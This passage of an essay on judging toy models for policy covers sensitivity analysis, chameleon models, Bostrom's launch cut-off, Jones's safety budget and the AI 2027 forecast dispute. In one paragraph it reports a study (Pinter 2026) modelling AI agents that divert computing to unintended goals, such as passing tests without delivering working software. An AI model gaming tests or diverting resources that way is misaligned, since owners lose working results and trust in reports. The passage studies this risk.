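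For any false assumption, we can ask whether it removes a disturbing factor or whether the conclusion depends on it. The conclusion of Jones's 2024 model clearly depends on the assumed curvature of utility, because the level of acceptable risk varies so much with it. Cartwright's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to apply a model's result outside the model. It does not show that such results never apply, since Schelling's conclusion survives quite large changes to his model.

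### Templates

Alexandrova (2008), in *Making Models Count*, asks how idealized models can lead to reliable policies, and argues that existing accounts misrepresent how people use these models. She and Northcott propose instead that a model often supplies only a template of the form "in a situation with certain characteristics, a feature F causes a behaviour B." The template leaves those characteristics unspecified, and they need not match the model's own assumptions. Once someone specifies them, the template becomes a causal hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

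Their case is the American government's 1994 auction of licences to use the radio spectrum. Badly designed auctions had embarrassed other countries. In New Zealand, where winners paid the second-highest bid and there was no minimum price, a student won a television licence with a bid of $5 and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. The American designers had game theory to draw on, but it gave reasons both for and against letting bidders see one another's bids. Bidders who can see them worry less about overpaying and may bid more, but they can also collude more easily, which lowers the price. No theorist had a model of the whole auction, in which hundreds of licences were on sale at once.

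Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, ran trial auctions with students. Some bidders stayed in only to push up a rival's price, and did so more when they could tell that the rival was still bidding. A rule's effect often depended on the other rules and on details such as the software. Plott's team therefore tested complete packages of rules and software, and paid students to try to derail them. The government's seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 raised $20 billion.

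Two theorists involved in the design, Preston McAfee and John McMillan, gave game theory most of the credit. But McMillan also says that the designers used their judgement where theory gave no answer, and he doesn't explain what justified those decisions. Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the experiments did. The designers learned from the models which features to consider, and from the experiments which combination worked.

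Leigh's argument about AI safety fits the template. F is that rivals and future people receive much of the benefit of a firm's safety work, and B is that firms spend too little on safety. The blank covers everything else that might matter, such as how much customers care about safety and what the law makes a firm pay after an accident. Researchers can test parts of that hypothesis on real firms. A legislator doesn't need to wait for those tests before holding a hearing, but has a much stronger reason to wait before writing spending requirements into law.

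### Chameleons

Cartwright complains that some economists carry their conclusions "far, far away from the models" in which they derived them, and use them to warn governments against trying to improve social welfare. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance economist at Stanford, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have a doubtful connection to the world but people still apply its conclusions to the world without enough criticism (*Chameleons*, 2020). When critics question the assumptions, defenders reply that the model is only a theoretical exercise, then go back to presenting its conclusion as policy advice once the questions stop.

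One of Pfleiderer's examples is the model in Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz's *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, which appeared after the 2008 financial crisis, while regulators were trying to make banks rely less on borrowed money. In the model, customers value safe, easily withdrawn deposits, and banks can remove the risk from their assets at no cost. Under these assumptions, banks should obviously borrow nearly all their funds. DeAngelo and Stulz acknowledged that they had left out important influences on real banks, but they still concluded that regulatory limits on borrowing make it harder for banks to compete with unregulated lenders.

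Pfleiderer thinks chameleons are easy to build, because a skilled modeller can start from the desired result and work backwards to assumptions that produce it. The mere existence of a model with a given conclusion is therefore weak evidence for that conclusion. He proposes that people filter models by checking their assumptions against what they already know about the world before taking the conclusions seriously. The bank model fails this check, because banks in 2008 plainly had not stripped the risk out of their assets. He rejects the reply that every model deserves equal standing until there are data to choose between them, since decisive data may never arrive.

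Applied literally, the filter would also reject Schelling's checkerboard and Spence's model in which college doesn't make students more productive. It works better when combined with Cartwright's distinction, so that it rejects only false assumptions on which the conclusion depends. It would then reject the case for letting banks borrow so heavily, which depends on their assets being safe, but keep Schelling's model, whose conclusion doesn't depend on square plots.

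Häggström's charge that Bostrom had given himself a "deniability clause" amounts to calling his model a chameleon. The filter can test Bostrom's factual assumptions, such as the yearly progress of safety research, but not his choice to count only people now alive, which is a moral premise that no fact could rule out. A minister who relies on the model has to accept or reject that premise openly.

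### Three conditions for policy

Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, two economists who study taxation, wanted a rule for deciding which theoretical results deserve a place in policy advice. In *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011) they set three conditions:

- The result must rest on a mechanism that is empirically relevant and of first-order importance to the problem.
- It must be reasonably robust to changes in the modelling assumptions.
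- The policy must be feasible, which means socially acceptable and not too complicated.

The conditions matter for a famous claim in economics, that governments should not tax income from capital in the long run. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd reached it separately in the mid-1980s. The intuition is that the effect of the tax compounds. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, leaving 3.5%. After ten years a saver has 13% less than without the tax, and after a century 76% less. A constant tax on capital income therefore acts like a tax on spending that rises the later the spending happens, while a tax on wages does not.

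In Judd's more surprising version, capitalists own all the capital and do no work, workers save nothing, and the government may care only about workers. Capitalists keep the capital stock steady only if their after-tax return matches their impatience, so a permanent tax shrinks the stock until the pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax. With less capital per worker, wages fall, and in the long run workers lose more in wages than they gain from the tax revenue.

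Economists treated this result as policy advice. Robert Lucas, who later won the Nobel prize, wrote in *Supply-Side Economics* (1990) that he had once wanted to tax capital gains like other income but now thought governments should not tax income from capital at all. He estimated that abolishing US taxes on capital income would raise the capital stock by about 35%, and called the policy the "largest genuinely free lunch" he had seen in 25 years. *Taxing Capital Income: A Bad Idea* (1999), by Andrew Atkeson, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, defended the result.

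Diamond and Saez disagreed, and recommended taxing capital income. The arithmetic behind the mechanism is sound, but the effect matters a lot only if families plan over generations, and many save little even for their own old age. The result is also fragile, because taxes on capital become useful once people face uncertain future earnings or can't borrow freely when young, since the revenue allows lower taxes on their wages. Taxing wages but not profits would be hard to enforce, because business owners would report their wages as profits. Chamley's plan also taxes existing capital heavily at first and then promises to stop, but every later government would have the same reason to start again.

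These objections all accept that the theorem is correct but question its relevance. *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) shows that the conclusion does not follow even in the models that Chamley and Judd used. Both proofs assumed that the economy, along with the mathematical weights attached to its constraints, reaches a suitable steady state, which often doesn't happen. In Judd's model, the outcome depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another when the return on saving changes. If it is below one, capitalists who expect high taxes later save more now to make up for them. The government then gains by promising high future taxes, and the long-run tax is positive and substantial. If it is above one, the tax does fall to zero, but that may take centuries. In Chamley's model, the tax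 rate can stay at its upper limit forever.

The case of an elasticity of exactly one is simple enough to work by hand. Capitalists then save a fixed fraction β of their wealth, whatever taxes they expect. To have $1 more capital next year, the government must leave them $1/β now, because they spend the rest. Workers pay that cost this year and receive the extra output next year, which the government also discounts by β. If R is the gross return on capital before tax, cost and benefit balance when

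1/β = β × R, which means R = 1/β²

Capitalists need a gross return of only 1/β to hold their wealth steady, and the tax takes the rest of what capital earns. If β is 0.96, capital earns 8.5% a year before tax and 4.2% after it. The long-run tax on capital income is therefore 51%, although economists had cited this model for three decades as an argument for not taxing capital income in the long run.

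Applying the philosophical accounts would not have exposed this error, since they all presuppose that the mathematics is correct. Nor would applying Pfleiderer's filter, because the mistaken step was a technical assumption about convergence, not a claim about people or firms. Jones's budget for AI safety, which appears to count one year's cost for ten years of spending, has had far less scrutiny than the Chamley–Judd theorem. Somebody should rework a toy model's derivation before anyone asks whether the model resembles the world. Even a correct derivation would not be enough to make the 51% a policy recommendation, because that figure, like the zero, depends on the assumptions that capitalists are immortal and workers never save.

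## Which inputs drive the answer?

Even when a toy model's mathematics is correct, its answer depends on the numbers people put into it. Some of those numbers affect the answer a lot and others hardly at all. Policymakers should know which are which before they ask experts to debate them. Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs. Uncertainty analysis, such as Jones's Monte Carlo simulation of his safety budget, only measures how uncertain the output is.

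### Changing one input at a time

Changing one input while keeping the others at their usual values shows how far that input moves the output, but the result can depend on what those usual values are. In Bostrom's simplest model, doubling the quality of life after AI raises the cut-off risk from 33% to 67% if that life lasts 60 years, but hardly changes it if that life lasts 1,400 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables for both lifespans, but an analyst who always started from 1,400 years would miss the larger effect.

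Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. An extreme example is the model

Y = X₁ × X₂

where each input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The natural baseline is the midpoint, zero. If X₂ stays at zero, Y stays at zero whatever happens to X₁, and the same holds the other way round. An analyst who changes one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine Y completely. With a baseline of X₂ = 1, the same analyst would find that X₁ matters a great deal.

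The problem gets worse as models gain inputs. Saltelli and Annoni show this with a cube in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Each side of the cube is one input's range, so every point in the cube is a combination of inputs. Someone who starts at the centre and varies one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all the inputs are extreme at once. The points they test all lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, 16% with five, as in Jones's simulation, and 0.25% with ten.

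None of this matters if the model is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, because changing an input by a given amount then has the same effect whatever values the inputs take. But models of AI risk are rarely linear, since most multiply probabilities together.

### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Its best-known version works with the variance of the output, V(Y), which is the average squared distance of Y from its mean. If the inputs are independent of one another, this variance splits exactly into parts:

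V(Y) = (sum of Vᵢ) + (sum of Vᵢⱼ) + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Here Vᵢ is the part due to input i alone, Vᵢⱼ is the part due to the interaction of inputs i and j, and so on up to the interaction of all k inputs. Dividing each part by V(Y) gives the Sobol indices, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol published in 1993. The two that analysts use most are

first-order index: Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

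The first-order index, Sᵢ, is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. To calculate it, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages Y over everything else, and finds how much that average varies as Xᵢ changes. The total index, Tᵢ, includes the input's own effect and all its interactions. To calculate it, one fixes all the other inputs and finds how much Y still varies when only Xᵢ moves. With three inputs, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

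In the example Y = X₁ × X₂, the variance of Y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If either input is fixed at any value, Y averages zero because the other input does, so both first-order indices are 0. The interaction accounts for all the variance, so both total indices are 1. Learning X₁ alone would not improve the best guess about Y, even though X₁ is essential to determining it.

Most models are too complicated for exact formulas, so analysts estimate the indices by Monte Carlo simulation. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, use a procedure of this kind:

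1. Choose a probability distribution for each input.
2. Draw two separate tables of random values, A and B, with one column for each input and one row for each run.
3. For each input i, make a copy of A but take column i from B.
4. Run the model on every row of every table.
5. To estimate Tᵢ, compare A with the copy. Matching rows differ only in input i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by V(Y), gives the total index.
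6. To estimate Sᵢ, compare B with the copy. Matching rows share only input i, so the covariance of their outputs, divided by V(Y), gives the first-order index.

With three inputs and 1,024 rows, the analysis takes 5,120 runs. A toy model can finish these quickly, which is an advantage over a simulation that needs days for each run.

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, needs fewer runs and so suits slower models. It starts from a random combination of inputs, moves one input by a fixed step and records the change in the output per unit of step. It then moves the next input from the new position, until every input has moved once, and repeats this from other random starting points. Ten starting points and three inputs need only 40 runs. The average size of an input's effects shows how much it matters, and a wide spread among them suggests interactions or curvature.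 In the example, the effect of moving X₁ always equals X₂, which has an average size of 0.5, so Morris screening detects an influence that one-at-a-time changes from zero would miss. It ranks the inputs but does not give their shares of the variance.

Jones's simple formula for the safety budget, effectiveness × risk × value of life, shows how much interactions can matter. Suppose the risk is anywhere from 0 to 2% and the value of life anywhere from 90 to 270 years of consumption, as in his simulation, and effectiveness is anywhere from zero to twice its central value. Risk and effectiveness then each account for 36% of the variance, the value of life for 9%, and interactions for the other 19%. The total indices, which include interactions, are 52% for risk, 52% for effectiveness and 16% for the value of life. The value of life matters least, though economists have studied it for decades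 and nobody has measured the other two inputs.

### What Bostrom's cut-off depends on

Bostrom's formula for the cut-off risk x can be written as

1 − x = remaining life now / (quality ratio × life after AI)

The left side is the lowest chance of success at which launching beats never launching. Taking logarithms turns the right side into a sum, so the inputs don't interact, and their shares of the variance depend only on their ranges. Suppose each input is log-uniform, which means that equal ratios are equally likely. For example, life after AI is as likely to be between 100 and 200 years as between 200 and 400. The variance of each input's logarithm is then (ln r)²/12, where r is the input's highest value divided by its lowest.

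| Input | Range | r | Variance of logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life now | 30 to 50 years | 1.67 | 0.022 | 2% |
| Life after AI | 60 to 1,400 years | 23.3 | 0.827 | 93% |
| Quality ratio | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.040 | 5% |

Almost all the uncertainty about the cut-off comes from one medical assumption, which is how far a superintelligence could slow or reverse ageing. The result changes little if we analyse the cut-off itself instead of its logarithm. Life after AI then has a first-order index of 87% and a total index of 92%.

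The median cut-off is 91%, and the middle 90% of cut-offs run from 59% to 98%. Narrowing the range for life after AI changes both the cut-offs and the shares:

| Life after AI | Median cut-off | Lowest to highest | Share: life now | Share: life after AI | Share: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 1,400 years | 91% | 17–99% | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| 300 to 1,400 years | 96% | 83–99% | 8% | 76% | 15% |
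| 1,000 to 1,400 years | 98% | 95–99% | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| 60 to 120 years | 68% | 17–88% | 21% | 39% | 39% |

If medicine is sure to deliver lifespans of at least 1,000 years, quality becomes the most influential input, but only because little uncertainty remains. The cut-off is at least 95% whatever the quality. If medicine can deliver lifespans of no more than 120 years, the cut-off remains very uncertain, and quality matters as much as lifespan. A sensitivity index is therefore hard to interpret unless the spread of the output is reported with it.

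An input can also have the largest effect on the cut-off without affecting the decision. If a minister puts the catastrophe probability at 10%, every combination in the original ranges favours launching, because the lowest possible cut-off is 17%. At a probability of 50%, only 2% of combinations count against launching. At 90%, nearly half do, and research on ageing could then change the decision. Analysts often use first-order indices to choose what to study next, but learning more about an input is useful to a government only if it could change what the government does.

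### More detail, more uncertainty

The minister's answer at 10% is less secure than it looks, because the simplest model sets the discount rate at zero. If the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 3% a year, the lowest possible cut-off falls from 17% to 7%, so some combinations of inputs now count against launching at a 10% risk. With every input at the middle of its range, the cut-off falls from 91% to 68%. Discounting also makes medicine matter less. At a 3% rate, raising life expectancy after AI from 60 to 1,400 years increases its discounted value only from 21 to 33 years, which matters less than doubling the quality of life.

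Puy and colleagues found that this pattern is common. In the more than two million artificial models they generated, the output usually became more uncertain as the models gained inputs and interactions. They also studied a model of radioactive waste leaking from a repository, through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock, into drinking water. Over the model's four stages, the number of inputs that mattered rose from one to two, then five, then six, and the uncertainty rose at every stage. The largest jump came when the waste left the buffer. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, which engineers can predict fairly well, rather than the dose that people receive.

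Adding detail does not always make a model's results more uncertain. Two of the epidemic models tested gave almost equally uncertain results, although one of them also included vaccination. Simpler models are not necessarily more accurate, either. A toy model may give a precise answer only because its author fixed the factors it leaves out without saying so, as with the zero discount rate. Adding one of those factors then reveals uncertainty that was already there.

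### What analysts do in practice

Saltelli and Annoni called changing one input at a time the most popular practice in the literature. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues tested this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) by reviewing the most cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields. They read 324 papers and kept 280, of which about 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used a global method. The rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. In the abstract, the share that failed to explore the inputs properly is 42%, which apparently leaves out the unclear cases. The reviewers could establish in only 8% of cases that the model was linear, which would make changing one input at a time adequate.

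Methods of sensitivity analysis vary by field. The 2017 preprint *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* covers 18 papers from economics and finance, of which eight changed one input at a time and five used global methods. In engineering, 38 papers used global methods and 16 changed one input at a time. These figures probably overstate how well modellers in general test their inputs, because the search found only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis and uncertainty in their title, abstract or keywords. Many models have no such analysis.

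Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. Scientists learn to think in terms of derivatives, which describe the effect of a small change in one variable. The effect of changing one input is also easy to interpret, and extreme combinations of inputs are more likely to crash a program. They count the crashes as an advantage of global methods, because they usually reveal errors in the code. Finally, an honest analysis may give a range so wide that the client doesn't want to see it, such as anything from a large profit to an equally large loss.

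The best-known policy example is the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. It estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as a permanent loss of 5–20% of consumption per person, as *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change* recounts. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), who included Stern, gave its basic conclusion as the claim that strong, early action would cost less than the damage it prevented. Much of the criticism concerned the discount rate, because most of the damage lies far in the future. Economists usually build this rate from three inputs:

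r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later; g is the growth rate of consumption; and η is the curvature of utility, which Jones's 2024 model calls θ. Stern used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. His critic William Nordhaus used about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. At Stern's rate, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $25 today. Switching only ρ to Nordhaus's value lowers this to $6, switching only η lowers it to $7, switching only g lowers it to $13, and switching all three lowers it to 47 cents. Each change alone reduces the present value by a factor of two to four, but together they reduce it by a factor of more than 50.

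Stern's team answered the critics with a sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) reports that this analysis looked weak when Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres examined it in 2010. Both sides had changed one factor at a time, and Saltelli and d'Hombres concluded that neither side's analysis helped to support its conclusions.

That seems right about the size of the damage, but even simple methods identified the source of the disagreement. The economist John Quiggin showed with a simple calculation that the discount rate drives Stern's result (*Sensitivity analysis*, 2006). Tol and Yohe (2009), in *The stern review*, used a transparent model that reproduced Stern's damage estimates, and found that those estimates depended heavily on time preference, the time horizon, and attitudes to risk and inequality. These methods could not show how often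 the case for early action would hold if all the inputs varied at once. Interactions between inputs were probably too large to ignore. Borgonovo, Anderson and colleagues (2012) analysed DICE, Nordhaus's own model of the climate and the economy, and found that interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance.

The ranking is useful even though it doesn't settle the dispute. Time preference is partly a moral question, so more climate data would not have resolved Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about it.

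### Where the ranges come from

Sobol indices are only as reliable as the input ranges used to calculate them. In the worked example, life after AI accounts for 93% of the variance because its range is so wide. The death rate behind Bostrom's 1,400 years comes from a range of 0.05–0.08% a year, which implies lifespans of 1,250 to 2,000 years. With that range, life after AI would account for only 23% of the variance. The mortality data are sound, but they are evidence only of how long people would live if AI gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old, not of whether AI can do that.

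The shape of a distribution also matters. If equal intervals between 60 and 1,400 years are equally likely, instead of equal ratios, the share of life after AI barely changes, to 90%. But its middle value rises from 290 years to 730, which raises the cut-off at the middle values from 91% to 96%. No choice of distribution is neutral. For example, in one of his later models, Bostrom represents ignorance about the initial risk by giving equal probability to seven values from 1% to 99%, which makes the average risk 50%.

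Modellers of AI risk have three main sources for such ranges. One is analogy. Bostrom, for example, uses the death rate of today's young adults, and Jones compares AI with Covid-19. An analogy gives a plausible number, but rarely any evidence of how far off that number could be.

Expert surveys are another source, and they give very wide ranges. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a mean catastrophe probability of 16%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0 to 70%. Jones's simulation uses 0–2%. Replacing his range with 0–70% in his simple formula would multiply the formula's average output by 35 but leave every variance share unchanged, because both ranges start at zero. Sensitivity indices show where the uncertainty in an answer comes from, but two very different answers can have identical indices.

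Researchers began to ask language models the survey question in 2026. The same study put it to 241 of them, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, against 23 for the researchers surveyed. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the researchers' answers have 25 times the variance. If this input accounts for half the variance of a model that adds up its inputs when the language models' range is used, it would account for 96% with the researchers' range. The language models probably repeat an average of what people have written, and about 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their narrow range is therefore not a sign that they know more. Treating their answers as 241 independent opinions would make the risk look much better understood than it is.

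Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asked leading language models for plausible values for a whole set of inputs. The paper, from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to goals the owners did not intend, such as passing a test without delivering working software, and this diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. For some inputs, the economy can settle into either a state with little diversion or one with a lot. The language models' central answers implied a single state with fairly little diversion, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses.

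Pinter presents this as an exploratory way to make the assumptions explicit, and says that measuring AI agents' preferences would need careful statistical work. That use is reasonable, since anyone can replace the numbers. But the figures would be a poor basis for deciding that diversion is not a problem, because they come from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, and nobody has checked them against how AI agents behave in real firms.

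Inputs may also be correlated. The worked example treats the length and quality of life after AI as independent, but a superintelligence that cures ageing would probably make life better as well. If the two were perfectly correlated, the variance of the logarithm would be 41% larger and would no longer split into a separate part for each input. Surveys seldom cover such correlations.

### Auditing the model as well as its inputs

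Even a perfect sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that the analyst chose to vary. Sensitivity auditing extends the examination to the rest of the modelling process, including who built the model and for what purpose. Lo Piano and colleagues set out its seven rules, which in plain words are:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the modellers have forgotten.
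3. Look for uncertainty that someone has exaggerated or played down.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question, and who loses from the answer.
7. Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.

Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. The European Commission had claimed that better scores would raise economic growth by a calculable amount. The published margins of error covered only statistical error in the scores, not other sources of uncertainty such as the exclusion of some immigrants and pupils with special needs. In some countries, these exclusions removed more than 5% of the pupils who should have taken the test. Lo Piano and colleagues also question the purpose of the test, which rests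 on valuing education for its contribution to the economy.

The same rules raise questions about Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Sobol indices don't answer. The most elaborate version of his model adds a series of imperfect safety tests, again without data for most of the numbers. In the forum post that introduced the paper, he sensibly advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers or the formal apparatus, but his abstract's claim that even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting depends on those numbers. As for who loses, he acknowledges that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, but an average over the whole world population hides that conflict.

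Auditing relies on judgement, which people can abuse. Saltelli and colleagues note that companies facing regulation tend to inflate uncertainty, while regulators tend to play it down. An AI developer could insist on a range of input values so wide that no rule seems justified, and a campaigner could choose one so narrow that a ban seems unavoidable. Suspicion can also go too far. A modeller's reply to such criticism, PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, points out that an uncertainty analysis may be incomplete only because the scientists lacked computing power, time or statistical training. Toy models need little computing power, but the people who build them can still lack the time or training.

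Official guidance already recommends much of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on models recommends methods that detect interactions between inputs and assess each input while all the others vary. The European Commission's guidelines for assessing proposed laws recommend sensitivity auditing, which includes sensitivity analysis, when the parties disagree about the nature of the problem. They also call for the parties to discuss which inputs matter, and which ranges to use, before anyone runs the model. For Bostrom's cut-off, that would mean asking researchers who study ageing whether 60 or 1,400 years is the better guess before asking anyone else about 97%.

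## What if the equations themselves are wrong?

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs but not its equations, so it addresses only parametric uncertainty. Structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the equations themselves, can be larger, and no choice of input ranges will reveal it.

The statistician David Draper showed how the two fit together in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). Suppose several rival structures, S, could describe the same thing, and each has some probability of being right. The variance of the output Y then splits exactly into two parts:

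V(Y) = E[V(Y | S)] + V[E(Y | S)]

The first part is the average spread within the models, which comes from uncertainty about their inputs. The second is the spread between the models' average answers. Suppose a minister trusts two models equally. One gives a catastrophe probability of 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The variance within the models is 4 and the variance between them is 100, so the combined standard deviation is about ten points. An adviser who used either model alone would report two points. Draper complained that analysts often do this when they use the data to pick one best structure and then proceed as if they knew it was correct.

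Draper's formula still assumes that one of the listed structures is right. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan dropped that assumption in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Leaving aside a scaling factor, they wrote

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x is the set of conditions, θ the model's inputs, and δ the discrepancy, the gap between model and reality that remains even when the inputs have their best values. Kennedy and O'Hagan applied this to radioactive fallout from a 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 plant in Siberia, where people had measured the contamination on the ground. They could compare the model with some of the measurements, estimate δ, and check the corrected model against the rest.

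Estimating δ requires observed outcomes to compare with the model's output. Without them, an analyst can still guess δ, but the answer will then contain that guess. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so every model that estimates the chance of one has this limitation.

Data on a related system help less than one might hope when a model's equations are wrong. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this in 2014 by fitting a model that ignores friction to data from an imaginary machine that loses more work to friction the harder it runs. Without a discrepancy term to account for the model's error, the estimate of the machine's efficiency was wrong, and more data only made it look more certain. Forecasters of AI progress are in a similar position, because they have plenty of data on what AI systems can do now and none on the future systems they are forecasting.

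### The curve in AI 2027

The best-documented dispute over the structure of a model of AI progress concerns the one published with Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. This timelines model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply.

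The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an AI's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. The AI 2027 forecasters used the stricter 80% version, which was 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

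They gave about 45% probability to horizons doubling at a steady rate, and about as much to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and the reduction is α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

However large n becomes, this total never exceeds T₀/α. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months and 10%, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for n and substituting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon, gives

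H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)) = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

H₀ only multiplies the curve, so it doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. The table gives the time until an AI can do a one-month task, taken as 167 working hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
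| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, criticizes a model in which an AI that starts 60 billion times further back arrives only 16 months later. A Reddit user had already rerun the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

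That December, the forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This answers the objection. Extended backwards at the same rate, the curve takes about 159 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, so the starting point matters a great deal. The published simulation did not link the starting point to the initial doubling time, but it always started from 15 minutes, so the omission misled only people who changed that input.

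Justifying the curve itself is harder. The forecasters mainly argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI gets there with finite computing power and research, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that long projects draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on those skills should come quickly once it starts. In reply, titotal argues that language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for one-hour jobs than for one-year jobs. Neither side had data on this. It is also unclear from the infinity argument when the acceleration begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and concedes that by his intuitions the equation is too aggressive at shorter lengths.

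### Six curves through the same points

METR's graph had 11 data points in 2025. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, both fit almost equally well. One, the AI 2027 curve with slightly different settings, reached infinity by 2030. The other, which also grows faster than an exponential, gave a time horizon of a few months at the same date.

The critique then offers six curves that a forecaster could defend, with dates for the two thresholds:

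| Assumption about growth | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating growth | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

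The six equations are not equally good, and titotal endorses none of them. Some fit only if one finds a reason to ignore the early points, as the AI 2027 forecasters did with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in a published graph. But the range from under a year to never comes entirely from the choice of equation, so better measurements of the starting horizon would hardly narrow it.

The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on their own blog. They still defended building the model, arguing that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone.

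### Errors, repairs and replacements

The critique also found plain mistakes. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start, rising to 8.5 in Lifland's version when the superhuman coder arrived. When run backwards to 2022, the equation gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. This happened because the code took the midpoint between 1.1 and 8.5 on a logarithmic scale, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the part above 1, which gives 1.87. A formula can be wrong even when its constants and input ranges look reasonable, and here the quickest way to find the error was to run the model into the past.

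The forecasters preferred the second, more elaborate method. Its write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark to estimate when AI would master it, but the code did not use the fit. Instead, each forecaster typed in a range of dates, and Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than those from the fit. Lifland said that the fit had informed the ranges.

Fixing the speed-up bug delayed the median arrival date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the forecasters' own, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

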